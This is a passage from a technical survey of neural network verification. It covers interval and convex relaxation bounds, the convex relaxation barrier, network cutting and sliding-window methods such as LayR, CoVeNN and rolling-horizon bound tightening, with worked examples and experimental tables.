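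For example, in linear layers of 100 neurons with independent weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/100, each row of |W| sums to about 8, so the computed half-widths grow about eightfold per layer. The tightest box also grows eightfold at the first layer but barely changes after that, because most of the contributions cancel. After five layers, the computed box is about 4,000 times too wide. Trained weights are not random, and inactive ReLUs remove some of the growth, so this example only illustrates how much the computed box can widen when it ignores cancellation.

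### A chain that returns its own input

The prefix of the running example computes a sum and a difference. Its weight matrix is

M = [[1, 1], [1, -1]],

and M times M is twice the identity, so M/2 undoes M. Now build a network from ten identical pairs of operations: each block applies M in one layer and M/2 in the next. Choose the biases so that both neurons have the value 1,024 at every hidden layer when the input is (0, 0), and subtract 1,024 at the output. Every ReLU is then on, and the network returns x1 and x2 unchanged.

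Suppose the verifier stores a box at every layer. Each row of |M| sums to 2, so the first layer turns a half-width of 1 into 2. This bound is tight, because the diamond extends to 2 in each coordinate. Each row of |M/2| sums to 1, so the second layer leaves the half-width at 2, although the true half-width is back to 1. The box at the intermediate layer allows the sum and the difference to reach their maximum together, and the second layer maps that combination to x1 = 2.

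The next block starts from the wider box and doubles it again. After ten blocks, the computed range of each output is [-1024, 1024], while the true range is [-1, 1]. The ReLUs don't contribute to this error, because no hidden interval goes below 0 (the widest is [0, 2048]) and so every neuron is provably on. A zonotope would carry the coefficients of x1 and x2 through all twenty layers and return the exact range.

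The over-approximation depends on where the verifier stores boxes as well as how many it stores. If it stores them only at the ends of blocks and handles the two layers in between exactly, the over-approximation does not grow, because the exact image at those points is a box. If it stores them only in the middle of each block, the total over-approximation is a factor of 2, because the map from one middle layer to the next is the identity. If it stores them at both positions, the map from each cut to the next turns the stored square into a diamond, which the next box encloses in a larger square, and repeating this produces the factor of 1,024.

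Computed widths can also shrink. If the absolute weights in every row add up to less than 1, each layer reduces the largest half-width. Replacing both M and M/2 with 0.4·M gives rows whose absolute weights add up to 0.8, and after twenty layers the computed half-width is about 0.0115. The true half-width is about 0.0000113, so the box is still 1,024 times too wide, but the excess may be too small to matter for the property. ReLUs can also narrow intervals. An unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds [-3, 1] has the output interval [0, 1], and a neuron that is off everywhere has an output interval of width zero.

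Developers can train a network to learn weights that keep its interval bounds narrow enough to be useful, by including those bounds in the training objective. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Gowal and others in which this approach worked well, even though interval bounds are often loose.

Even so, some imprecision builds up in such networks. Fischer and colleagues propagated boxes through a robustly trained digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. They compared the box for an image with an arbitrary 2 × 2 patch to the box for the same image with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. The second box contained the first in 61.40% of cases after one layer and in 82.70% after five. They attribute the increase partly to the boxes becoming less precise at each layer and partly to the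 network bringing the activations of similar images closer together, but the experiment does not separate these two causes.

### Lost correlation, relaxed ReLUs and convexity

Boxes lose the correlation between neurons. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, break a network down into elementary operations such as scaling a value, adding two values, applying a ReLU and copying a value. Interval arithmetic handles scaling, addition and ReLU on a box without error, even when the ReLU is unstable. The error comes from copying, which turns a value x in an interval B into the pair (x, x). These pairs lie on a diagonal line, but interval arithmetic replaces the line with the whole square B × B. It therefore loses precision only when one value feeds several neurons whose outputs are later combined.

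Shapes that do track correlations lose precision at unstable ReLUs instead. The maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1 can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). The ReLU's input ranges from -1 to 1, so the triangle around this neuron has the line (x1 - x2 + 1)/2 as its upper side. At x1 = x2 = 1 the ReLU is 0 but the line is at 0.5, so the computed upper bound is 1.5 instead of 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation that handles the ReLU together with x2 also yields the inequality ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ 1 - x2, which lowers the bound to exactly 1.

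The triangle's error grows when earlier bounds are loose. At z = 0, its upper side lies -ul/(u - l) above the true ReLU, where l and u are the neuron's lower and upper bounds. This gap is 0.75 for bounds of -1 and 3, and it grows to 1.33 if errors in earlier layers widen the bounds by 1 on each side. A neuron with true bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 is stable, so it has no error, but the same widening makes it unstable and introduces an error of about 0.44. Salman and colleagues list this recursive loosening of bounds as a separate source of looseness and warn that it can be a problem in very deep networks.

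Suppose now that a verifier tracks all correlations and handles every ReLU exactly, but the interface set has to be convex. Let x range over [-1, 1] and let the prefix compute

h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(-x).

For positive x the activation is (x, 0), and for negative x it is (0, -x). The exact image is therefore L-shaped, with one arm along each axis. At least one coordinate is always 0, so the smaller of the two is 0. The suffix computes that smaller coordinate as h2 - ReLU(h2 - h1), and the property to prove is that it stays below 0.4.

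No convex interface set is enough to prove this. The set has to contain (1, 0), which x = 1 produces, and (0, 1), which x = -1 produces. Because it is convex, it also contains their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the smaller coordinate is 0.5. The tightest convex set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best upper bound it gives on the smaller coordinate is 0.5. A more powerful verifier for the suffix would not help, because the suffix does violate the property at (0.5, 0.5).

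Dividing the input range at x = 0 solves the problem, since each half maps to a single straight arm. Cutting the network one step earlier, before the two ReLUs, also solves it. The pre-activations (x, -x) form a line segment, which is convex, so a complete verifier can prove the property on the rest of the network. The convexity error therefore depends on both the input region and the cut.

### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

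The same two neurons can also classify points on a line. Let

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x),

which equals 1 - |x|. It is positive at 0 and negative at -2 and 2, and it keeps the correct sign at every distance less than 1 from each of these three points. Interval arithmetic can prove this around -2 and 2, where one of the ReLUs is off. Around 0, it gives both ReLUs the interval [0, ε] when x may vary by ε, and so computes a lower bound of 1 - 2ε for f. The true minimum is 1 - ε. The proof fails as soon as ε reaches 0.5, although the property holds up to 1.

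Mirman and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network can fix this completely. For the points -2, 0 and 2 with alternating signs, no feed-forward ReLU network of any size lets interval arithmetic verify the correct sign at every radius below 1 around all three points. By continuity, a network that is correct at all these radii must output 0 at both -1 and 1, where the regions of opposite sign meet. By a more general theorem, if a ReLU network gives the same output v on a compact set of inputs, some box in the relative interior of the smallest box around those inputs has a computed output range that contains v. Here the smallest box is [-1, 1], so interval arithmetic cannot exclude an output of 0 on some interval strictly between -1 and 1. That interval fits inside some radius below 1 around 0, and verification fails at that radius.

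The theorem rules out perfect provability, meaning provability at every radius up to the limit, but it does not show that a useful margin is impossible. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier result by Baader, Mirman and Vechev that, for any continuous piecewise linear function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance. Such a network can therefore make the three-point example provable at a radius of 0.99.

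The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. Suppose such a network must output exactly the right label at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, where the labels alternate between -1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that for any radius α with 0 < α ≤ 1, interval arithmetic cannot verify that the output has the right sign within α of every point once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify such points correctly, so the limit comes from the interval analysis.

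### The convex barrier

More precise methods are also limited. Salman and colleagues consider verifiers that encode the whole network as one convex optimisation problem. These verifiers represent affine layers exactly and replace each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, both valid between the known limits on its input. For a ReLU, the tightest such bounds give the triangle relaxation.

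Some researchers had hoped to do better through Lagrangian duality, which moves constraints into the objective as weighted penalties and so produces a valid bound for any choice of weights. Salman and colleagues prove two theorems about this approach:

- If the bounding functions have finite Lipschitz constants, meaning that their slopes are bounded, the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum.
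- If no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input to that layer, the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same value as the dual of the tightest layer-wise relaxation.

Both conditions hold for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over non-overlapping windows, among others. Given the same bounds on each neuron in these networks, every method in the family has the same limit on how tight its results can be, whether it works with the relaxed problem or with a dual. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

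The barrier applies only when each activation is relaxed as a function of its own pre-activation alone. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) describe a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time, and report that their fast algorithm based on it outperforms the strongest possible algorithm subject to the barrier. Other verifiers relax several neurons jointly, which raises the question of whether relaxing enough neurons together could remove the error altogether.

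Mao and colleagues answer no. They study the most precise relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of all input-output pairs of each layer, with every neuron included. Real verifiers can only approximate this relaxation, because computing it already takes a lot of computation for large networks. Their key lemma, restated in the terms used here, applies when the inputs form a convex polytope. Suppose we cut the network at any layer, use the convex hull of the exact image as the interface set, and bound the suffix exactly on that hull. By the lemma, the layer-by-layer relaxation of the whole network never gives a better bound than this.

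The lemma also implies that a split proof with a single cut, the tightest convex interface set and a complete verifier for the suffix is at least as precise as any layer-by-layer convex relaxation. In practice, an interface set close to the tightest one is hard to obtain.

Mao and colleagues use the lemma to prove that the error has no upper limit. For any non-trivial convex input polytope and any number T, there is a ReLU network whose computed minimum is at least T below the true minimum, and another whose computed maximum is at least T above the true maximum. Their construction uses a bent line, like the L above. The suffix takes its extreme value at a point in the hull but off the line, and larger output weights make the error as large as desired. They also prove that the computed output range can be any number of times wider than the true range.

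Relaxing several consecutive layers together has the same limit, even when the number of layers grows with the network. Suppose the relaxation takes the exact convex hull over every window that covers a fixed fraction of the depth, say 90%. One can still separate the prefix from the suffix with layers that only copy their input, adding enough of them that no window reaches both. If the prefix and suffix have six layers in total, 64 copying layers bring the depth to 70, while a window covers only 63. The network still computes the same function, but the relaxation again treats every point in the hull at the cut as reachable. Only a window over the entire network guarantees exact bounds.

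Mao and colleagues extend the result of unbounded absolute error to sigmoid and tanh networks, and have formalised their proofs in Lean so that a computer can check them. The theorems describe the worst case, because the bad network is chosen after the relaxation. They do not predict how large the convexity error is in a typical trained network.

### Two ways to restore completeness

The barrier applies to a fixed network and an undivided input region, and Mao and colleagues show that changing either can remove the error. One option is to add a small clipping network at the output. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output y, the addition computes

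m + ReLU(y - m) - ReLU(y - n).

This leaves every real output unchanged and moves anything outside [m, n] to the nearest end. A relaxation that considers the two ReLUs jointly bounds their difference between 0 and n - m, so it returns exact bounds however loose the earlier bounds were. But knowing m and n already solves the verification problem, and Mao and colleagues say that the construction is not practical. Its value is theoretical, in that it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. No relaxation of single neurons can do this, even for the maximum of two inputs.

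The other option is to divide the inputs into convex polytopes whose images remain convex polytopes after every layer. The hull then adds no points to the image of any piece, so the relaxation is exact on each one, and the smallest lower bound and largest upper bound over all pieces are the true bounds. In the L-shaped example, two pieces are enough.

Branch and bound can produce such pieces by splitting unstable neurons. If each neuron is relaxed separately, splitting may have to continue until every neuron is stable, whereas with the joint relaxation it can stop once every piece has a convex image. For the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, computed one comparison at a time, the joint relaxation needs one piece, while separate relaxation needs 2^(d-1), or 524,288 for d = 20. Mao and colleagues describe the joint relaxation's worst-case number of pieces as strictly lower in general, but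 their proposition proves only that it is never higher, and the two numbers are equal when no neuron is unstable. They also warn that finding and merging the convex pieces may take a lot of computation.

### What back-substitution keeps and a cut discards

Bound propagation can avoid much of the wrapping effect by substituting back to the inputs. To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden activations. It replaces each activation that has a positive weight with its upper line and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line. It then writes the pre-activations in terms of the layer before, collects the weights, and repeats the process until only inputs remain. If A is the resulting row of weights and each input may move by ε from a centre c, the bound is

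A·c + ε · Σ|A_j| + a constant.

The verifier multiplies the matrices with their signs intact and takes absolute values only once, at the input. When every ReLU is active, this gives the tightest box.

In the ten-block chain, the weights for the first output start as (1, 0), become (1/2, 1/2) in the middle of the last block and return to (1, 0) at its beginning. They do the same in every block, so the upper bound at the input is 1.

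The method still needs lower and upper limits for every hidden neuron, but only to determine the lines that relax each ReLU. The verifier does not restart from the box these limits form at each layer, the way it would from an interface set.

The substitution has to stop at a cut. The verifier takes the largest value of a weighted sum of the hidden activations over the interface set, instead of carrying the weights back through the prefix. In the running example, the weights are (1/2, 1/2), and stopping at the box gives y ≤ 2 instead of y ≤ 1.

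No precision is lost if the interface set already contains an inequality for exactly that row, with the bound that the prefix would have given. But there can be many rows, because they depend on the property and on the lines chosen in the suffix, and every neuron in the suffix needs rows for its own lower and upper bounds. With three hidden layers of 200 neurons after the cut, there can be 1,200 rows, not counting those for the output. An interface set with a short description contains inequalities for only a few of them.

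Experiments by Salman and colleagues show that keeping the connection to the inputs does not make the bounds tight. They tested digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and computed upper bounds on the robust error, which is the share of test images that are misclassified either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. The table compares backward propagation of linear bounds, the tightest layer-wise relaxation and a mixed-integer program with a one-hour time limit. For the mixed-integer program, it gives the range in which the true error must lie.

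| Training method and ε | Mixed-integer program | Tightest layer-wise relaxation | Backward linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the normally trained network, the tightest relaxation improves the bound by 8.7 percentage points, but the bound still exceeds the true error by at least 12.9 points. On the network trained for provable robustness, all the methods come close to the true error. These 2019 results show the over-approximation from relaxing ReLUs when all layers stay in one problem. A box at every layer would add further over-approximation, which the experiment did not measure. The tightest relaxation is also impractical for routine use, as the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

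The work of full back-substitution grows with the square of the network's depth, because the verifier computes limits for the neurons of every layer and substitutes all the way back to the input each time. For 20 layers, that means 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 layer steps. If the verifier cuts the network into four parts of five layers and stops each substitution at the nearest cut, it needs only 4 × 15 = 60 steps.

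## Where to cut, and when windows should overlap

The ten-block chain showed that the position of the cuts can matter a lot. In networks with skip connections, some positions are also much more awkward than others.

### Valid cuts and skip connections

A computation graph has a node for each operation, such as a convolution or an addition, and an arrow for each value that one operation passes to another. The graph of a feed-forward network has no loops. Cutting the graph divides its nodes into a prefix, which contains the inputs, and a suffix, which contains the outputs, so that no arrow runs from the suffix back to the prefix. The arrows from the prefix to the suffix form the cut. If backward arrows were allowed, the prefix could need a value that only the suffix computes, and the two proofs would depend on each other.

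Suppose a residual block takes an input x between -1 and 1. The main path computes h = ReLU(x), a skip connection carries x around the ReLU, and the block outputs y = x - h. The output equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so it lies in [-1, 0].

If the block is cut just before the subtraction, two arrows cross the cut, one carrying h and one carrying x, so the interface set must cover both. A box with h in [0, 1] and x in [-1, 1] lets the two vary independently, which allows any y from -2 to 1. Adding the inequalities of the triangle relaxation narrows this range to [-1, 0], because h ≥ x gives y ≤ 0, and h ≤ (x + 1)/2 gives y ≥ (x - 1)/2, which is at least -1. A skip connection can thus be part of the interface, but the set may then have to relate its values to those on the main path.

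The alternative is to keep the whole block in one part. Only x crosses a cut before the block, and only y crosses a cut after the subtraction. In a block with n values on each path, a cut through the middle needs 2n coordinates, while a cut at either end needs n. Long skip connections leave less choice, because every cut between their two ends has to cross them.

### Choosing among the valid cuts

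A cut should contain few neurons, since a box needs two proved bounds for each. It should also add little over-approximation and leave parts that fit into the verifier's memory. The number of cuts should be small, because each new interface set is another source of error. These aims conflict, because smaller parts require more cuts, and the narrowest layer may be so close to one end that the larger part is almost as hard to verify as the original network. If a cut leaves 35 of 40 unstable neurons on one side, the worst case is still 34 billion leaves, compared with about two million for an even split.

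CoVeNN, the tool from *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, chooses cuts automatically with four heuristics:

- It prefers cuts at the inputs of layers, because existing verifiers handle the resulting input and output shapes well.
- It prefers minimum cuts, because they give the interface set fewer dimensions.
- It prefers later cuts, to reduce imprecision in computing the interface set. One cut is later than another if, for each of its nodes, some node of the earlier cut lies on every path from the input to that node.
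- It makes the parts as large as the underlying verifier can handle, so that there are fewer of them.

In a residual network, the second heuristic favours cuts between blocks. The last two together pack as many layers as possible into each part. Dividing the unstable neurons equally would be better for the worst-case search, but CoVeNN is mainly meant to reduce memory use. On a 24 GB graphics card, the complete verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could process residual networks with up to nine blocks but ran out of memory at twelve.

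The heuristics divide networks into few parts. CoVeNN left a network with six residual blocks whole, divided the networks with 12 and 18 blocks into two parts each, and divided one with 36 blocks and 110 layers into three. It is unclear how much each heuristic contributes, because the developers' parameter study varied how CoVeNN tightens its interface sets but not its rules for cutting.

### Natural bottlenecks

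Some architectures have an obvious place to cut. An autoencoder compresses its input into a small latent layer and then reconstructs the input from it, so all information passes through that layer. CoVeNN's developers built three variational autoencoders, based on the one in the image generator Stable Diffusion, and trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They describe these networks as naturally decomposable at the latent layer. They tried to prove that the reconstruction stays close to the original photograph when the input changes slightly.

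With NeuralSAT as its verifier, CoVeNN proved all 20 properties of the base model and 19 of 20 for a version with twice as many neurons. For a deeper version it proved only 5 of 20, and the other 15 runs timed out. The deeper version differs from the base model mainly in having 28 layers instead of 20. It has about as many neurons (44,000 against 43,000), and its latent layer is probably narrower. If each 4 × 4 convolution in the encoder halves the image's height and width, as is usual, the deeper version has 64 latent values and the base model has 256.

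A narrow cut limits how many numbers describe the interface set, but those numbers can still be hard to compute. If only one neuron crosses the cut and the input region is connected, the exact image is an interval because the prefix is continuous, so a box describes it exactly. But finding the ends of that interval is a verification problem on the entire prefix, with all its unstable neurons. With two neurons, the image can already be the L shape for which no convex interface set worked. The suffix may also be very sensitive to the values it receives. If it multiplies one latent value by 100, a bound that is too loose by 0.01 at the cut is too loose by 1 at the output.

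The verifier must also support the layers on both sides of a cut. When the developers replaced NeuralSAT with α,β-CROWN, CoVeNN proved 4 of 20 properties for the base autoencoder and none for the wider one. They suspect incomplete support for transposed convolutions, which the decoder uses to enlarge the image, though they also did little tuning.

### Windows that overlap

Overlapping windows discard less information about the prefix than a hard cut does. To bound a neuron in layer k, the verifier encodes the last w layers in detail and starts from the box it has proved for layer k - w. It repeats this for each neuron to be bounded in layer k, stores the new box and moves the window forward one layer. Consecutive windows share w - 1 layers, so the verifier never relies on the most recent box alone.

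Like a chain of cuts, the method is sound because each window starts from a box that the verifier has already proved. It is interval arithmetic when w = 1, and if the window reaches back to the input, each neuron gets its own monolithic encoding of the layers before it. Every window has to start at a valid cut, so a skip connection that enters the window from an earlier layer also needs a stored bound.

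In the ten-block chain, storing a box at every layer gave a range 1,024 times too wide. A window of two layers removes this error because M/2 undoes M in either order, so the map across each full window is the identity. The stored half-widths, 2 in the middle of each block and 1 at its end, are the true values, and the output range is exact.

The window must be long enough to cover the layers whose effects cancel. Suppose a block applies M, then a layer that copies its input, then M/2. A two-layer window for the block's output starts after M, from a box that omits the relation between the sum and the difference, so the computed half-width is 2 instead of 1. A three-layer window includes M and gives the correct half-width.

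### Divide and Slide

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Divide and Slide*, built this idea into a tool called LayR, which computes output ranges for networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. It works as follows:

1. Compute an initial interval for every neuron, by intersecting the results of interval arithmetic and ERAN, a bound-propagation tool.
2. Enclose each activation function in a single convex polygon over its interval.
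3. Go through the layers in order and select the neurons with the highest scores. The score is the width of the neuron's interval divided by the number of polygons it already has, and in fully connected layers it also includes the weight in the next layer.
4. Give each selected neuron one more polygon, with 0/1 variables that determine which polygon applies. Then solve a mixed-integer program over the last s layers to tighten the neuron's interval.
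5. Repeat the pass through the network a fixed number of times.

Using more polygons approximates the activation curve more closely. When every window reaches back to the input, the computed range converges to the true one as the number of polygons grows. Huang and colleagues point out that this convergence is not guaranteed for shorter windows, because adding polygons inside a window cannot restore the dependencies lost by starting from a box.

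The experiments covered seven networks, with four images each. Pixels could change by 0.01 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and by 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how much LayR narrowed the output range for the correct label, relative to the initial estimate, and how long the refinement took.

| Network | Neurons | Window | Range narrowed by | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 fully connected layers | 500 | 3 | 26% to 55% | 909 to 1,034 |
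| MNIST, 7 fully connected layers | 700 | 3 | 10% to 57% | 977 to 2,645 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 14,966 | 3 | 28% to 32% | 3,016 to 3,062 |
| MNIST, ConvMed | 20,962 | 3 | 53% to 60% | 10,717 to 12,913 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 21,262 | 3 | 57% to 80% | 14,984 to 18,573 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 32,082 | 3 | 29% to 32% | 12,864 to 15,101 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSuper | 87,394 | 2 | 2% to 4% | 6,830 to 10,545 |

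Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result on the largest network to its shorter window. That is plausible, but the network was also much larger than the others, so this comparison can't separate the effect of window length from that of size. A better test used windows of one, two and three layers on the three convolutional MNIST networks. Longer windows mostly gave tighter ranges but took much longer to run. In another comparison, LayR without any 0/1 variables worked well on ConvSmall but fell behind on the two deeper networks. All these experiments measured the width of the ranges, not how many properties the ranges were tight enough to prove.

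### Windows for two copies of a network

Global robustness requires that any two allowed inputs that differ by at most δ per coordinate give outputs that differ by at most ε, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. An ordinary cut works badly here because it bounds each copy's activations in a separate box, which loses the information that the two copies' activations are close together.

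Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, add a variable at every hidden neuron for the difference between the two copies of the network. Their interface set consists of intervals for one copy's activations and intervals for the differences. It is in effect a box with difference constraints, each linking a neuron to its twin.

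Their example has two inputs between -1 and 1, a perturbation of at most 0.1 and these neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(-0.5·x1 + x2)
- y = ReLU(h1 - h2)

The true change in y is at most 0.2. With a separate box for each copy, both hidden neurons range over [0, 1.5], so y also ranges over [0, 1.5] in each copy and the computed change is 1.5, which is 7.5 times too large. With difference variables, each hidden neuron changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, because a ReLU never increases a difference. The change in y is then at most 0.3. This bound is still 1.5 times too large because the intervals for the two differences don't capture that both depend on the same changes in x1 and x2.

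The full algorithm computes these intervals layer by layer, with a window of W layers. It relaxes most ReLUs to linear inequalities and keeps an exact encoding only for those where the relaxation is least accurate. With W = 2, on networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons that predict cars' fuel consumption, the certified ε was 13% to 40% above the true value. With 32 neurons, it took 5 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for an exact mixed-integer program and over 24 hours for Reluplex, an early complete verifier. With 64 neurons, the window method took 50 seconds, and neither exact method finished within a day.

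For larger MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues used W = 3 and compared the certified ε with the largest change an attack could find. On a convolutional network with 5,824 hidden neurons, certification took 3.5 hours and gave bounds of 1.521 and 1.175 for two outputs, while the attack found changes of 0.519 and 0.407. The true values lie between these figures, so the bounds are at most about three times too large.

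A loose bound can still be good enough. In a simulated car-following system, Wang and colleagues certified that small changes to the camera image shift the network's distance estimate by at most 0.0568. They added 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error, and the total of 0.1298 stayed below the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate. But 0.0730 is the largest error they measured on a dataset, so the safety argument also depends on the assumption that no other image gives a larger one.

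*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) introduces a tool called TwoSafe and reports verifying global robustness on networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could handle. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to the same problem.

### Rolling horizons

Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, use windows as preparation for a monolithic proof. For every neuron in layer t, they solve two mixed-integer programs, one for its largest and one for its smallest pre-activation. Each program encodes the ReLUs between layers s and t exactly and includes all bounds already known for those layers. The horizon H is the maximum number of affine layers in a window. In a network with five affine layers, the windows (s, t)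 are:

- for H = 2: (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4)
- for H = 3: (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 4)
- for H = 4: (0, 2), (0, 3) and (0, 4)

The first layer needs no window, because interval arithmetic is already exact there. The 0/1 variables allow tighter bounds than the convex relaxation barrier permits. The solver stops once it proves that a neuron is always on or always off, because a tighter bound would not simplify the encoding further. It also stops after 30 seconds and keeps the best bound it has proved. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so Zhao and colleagues ran the neurons' programs in parallel on 512 processor threads.

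The last step encodes the whole network, with the new bounds as additional constraints. A window that is too short therefore makes the final program slower to solve but doesn't make a true property unprovable. LayR instead takes the output range directly from the last window, so it can't recover precision lost in the windows.

Zhao and colleagues used the MNIST benchmark from the verification competition, whose networks have 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They set H to 2, 3 and 5 for the networks with three, five and seven layers. The table compares five ways of computing bounds, each followed by the same final program, on 85 instances with a 20-minute limit. CROWN is a linear bound-propagation method, and α-CROWN also tunes the slopes of its lower bounds. Decided instances include those where the solver found a counterexample.

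| Source of the bounds | Unstable neurons, average | Width of bounds, average | Instances decided | Total time, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96.2 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 53.5 | 61 | 346 s |
| Windows back to the input | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 202 s |
| Rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 155 s |

The rolling horizon gives slightly narrower bounds than windows that reach back to the input, probably because the 30-second limit stops the larger programs further from their optimum. If the solver finished every program, the longer windows would give bounds at least as narrow, because a longer window only adds constraints. The longer windows did better when Zhao and colleagues relaxed the final program to a linear one. The lower bound on the safety margin then averaged -0.64 with the longer windows and -24.77 with the rolling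 horizon. A bound of zero or more would have proved the property immediately.

On one difficult instance, the method stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers with H = 2, while with H = 3 it stabilised almost as many as the windows that reached back to the input. The rolling horizon also decided this instance within five minutes, which no competition tool had managed at the time. The time comparison in the table somewhat favours the window methods, which had hundreds of processor threads, while the bound-propagation methods used one graphics card and were cheaper to run. The bound-propagation methods were also faster and decided more instances when little time was available.

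For networks with skip connections, Zhao and colleagues propose a breadth-first search backwards through the computation graph to find every layer a window needs, but their experiments covered only plain chains of layers.

### Later variants

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) further reduces the number of 0/1 variables in each program. It bounds neurons layer by layer, with programs that treat only a small selection of ReLUs exactly. In an experiment on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, the bounds for the third layer were much tighter when the second layer's bounds came from these programs instead of linear ones. This supports solving many small problems in the early layers before attempting a large one at the output.

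*SART* (2026) starts from an encoding that halves the number of 0/1 variables in the last hidden layer only. This saves little in a deep network, so its LayerABS procedure moves a window through the network and treats each intermediate layer in turn as if it were the last. It carries the tightened bounds forward, which fixes some later neurons as on or off before the window reaches them. If the result is still "unknown", LayerABS encodes the last few layers exactly, usually two, and keeps the approximate constraints for all earlier layers. This final step resembles a hard cut near the output and, like a hard cut, can fail to prove a true property.

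## Computing the interface forward from the input and tightening it

The simplest way to get an interface set is to propagate bounds from the input region to the cut and use the resulting box. This already proves that the prefix maps the input region into the box, so the verifier only has to prove the suffix, with the box as its input region.

The prefix then takes little compute, because the search that can grow exponentially covers only the suffix's unstable neurons. But the verifier never splits cases in the prefix, so it can't recover any precision that the bounding pass loses there.

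### Verifying only the suffix

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, propose this method to fit verification problems onto Ising machines. An Ising machine is a physical device that searches for the lowest-energy state of many interacting two-state units, called spins. The programmer encodes each yes/no decision as a spin, so the number of spins limits the size of the problem. If the machine solves the whole problem alone, the continuous quantities need spins too, because they must be written as binary fractions. Even for a small ReLU network that classifies iris flowers, this took 198 to 338 spins on average, depending on the size of the perturbation.

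In the paper's partitioning scheme, an ordinary computer bounds the cut layer with interval arithmetic or CROWN, and the Ising solver receives only the layers after the cut. For each wrong class, the solver minimises the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score within these bounds. If every minimum is positive, the classification is robust. One of the digit classifiers has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs. Cutting it after the first hidden layer would leave the solver with 32 on/off decisions instead of 96, and 64 continuous inputs instead of 784.

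Li and colleagues note that the partitioned problem is still sound but no longer complete, because the box replaces the exact image. Their experiments don't measure how many proofs are lost as a result. They also report a decomposition that agreed with an exact solver in all 20 tests on networks with piecewise linear activations. But that decomposition separates the on/off decisions from the continuous variables and keeps every layer in the problem, so the result doesn't apply to a cut by depth.

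Whether tighter bounds help depends on what makes the box too large. They can't help in the running example, where even the smallest box fails. They can help after a single block of the ten-block chain, where interval arithmetic gives a box of half-width 2 and the smallest box has half-width 1. If the suffix is safe up to a half-width of 1.5, verification fails on the computed box but succeeds on the smallest one.

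The verifier can narrow the computed box by searching the prefix more precisely, but that takes two searches per neuron. A cut through a convolutional network can contain thousands of neurons, so the verifier has to choose which bounds to tighten and how far.

### How CoVeNN tightens the boxes

Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer presented CoVeNN at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. It uses an existing verifier for all the proofs and decides what to ask it. The user sets three numbers: P, the number of neurons to tighten at each cut in each round; F, a factor between 0 and 1 that determines how ambitious the new bounds are; and r, the maximum number of rounds. The algorithm works as follows:

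1. Split the network into K parts, using the heuristics for choosing cuts.
2. Go through the parts in order. For each one, have the verifier compute coarse bounds on the outputs from the box at the inputs.
3. Compare the bounds on the final output with the property. If they are tight enough, report a proof.
4. Otherwise start a round. For each part except the last, use gradient search to find a low and a high value that each output neuron really reaches.
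5. Form a candidate interval for each neuron, between the values found by the search and the bounds already proved.
6. Select the P neurons with the widest candidate intervals, and have the verifier try to prove the two candidate bounds for each.
7. Replace the stored bounds of these neurons with the bounds that the verifier proved.
8. When all K - 1 boxes are up to date, run the verifier on the last part. If it proves the property, report a proof. If not, start another round, and report "unknown" after r rounds.

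Let [L_o, U_o] be a neuron's current proved interval, and let L_s and U_s be the lowest and highest values that the gradient search found. The candidate bounds are

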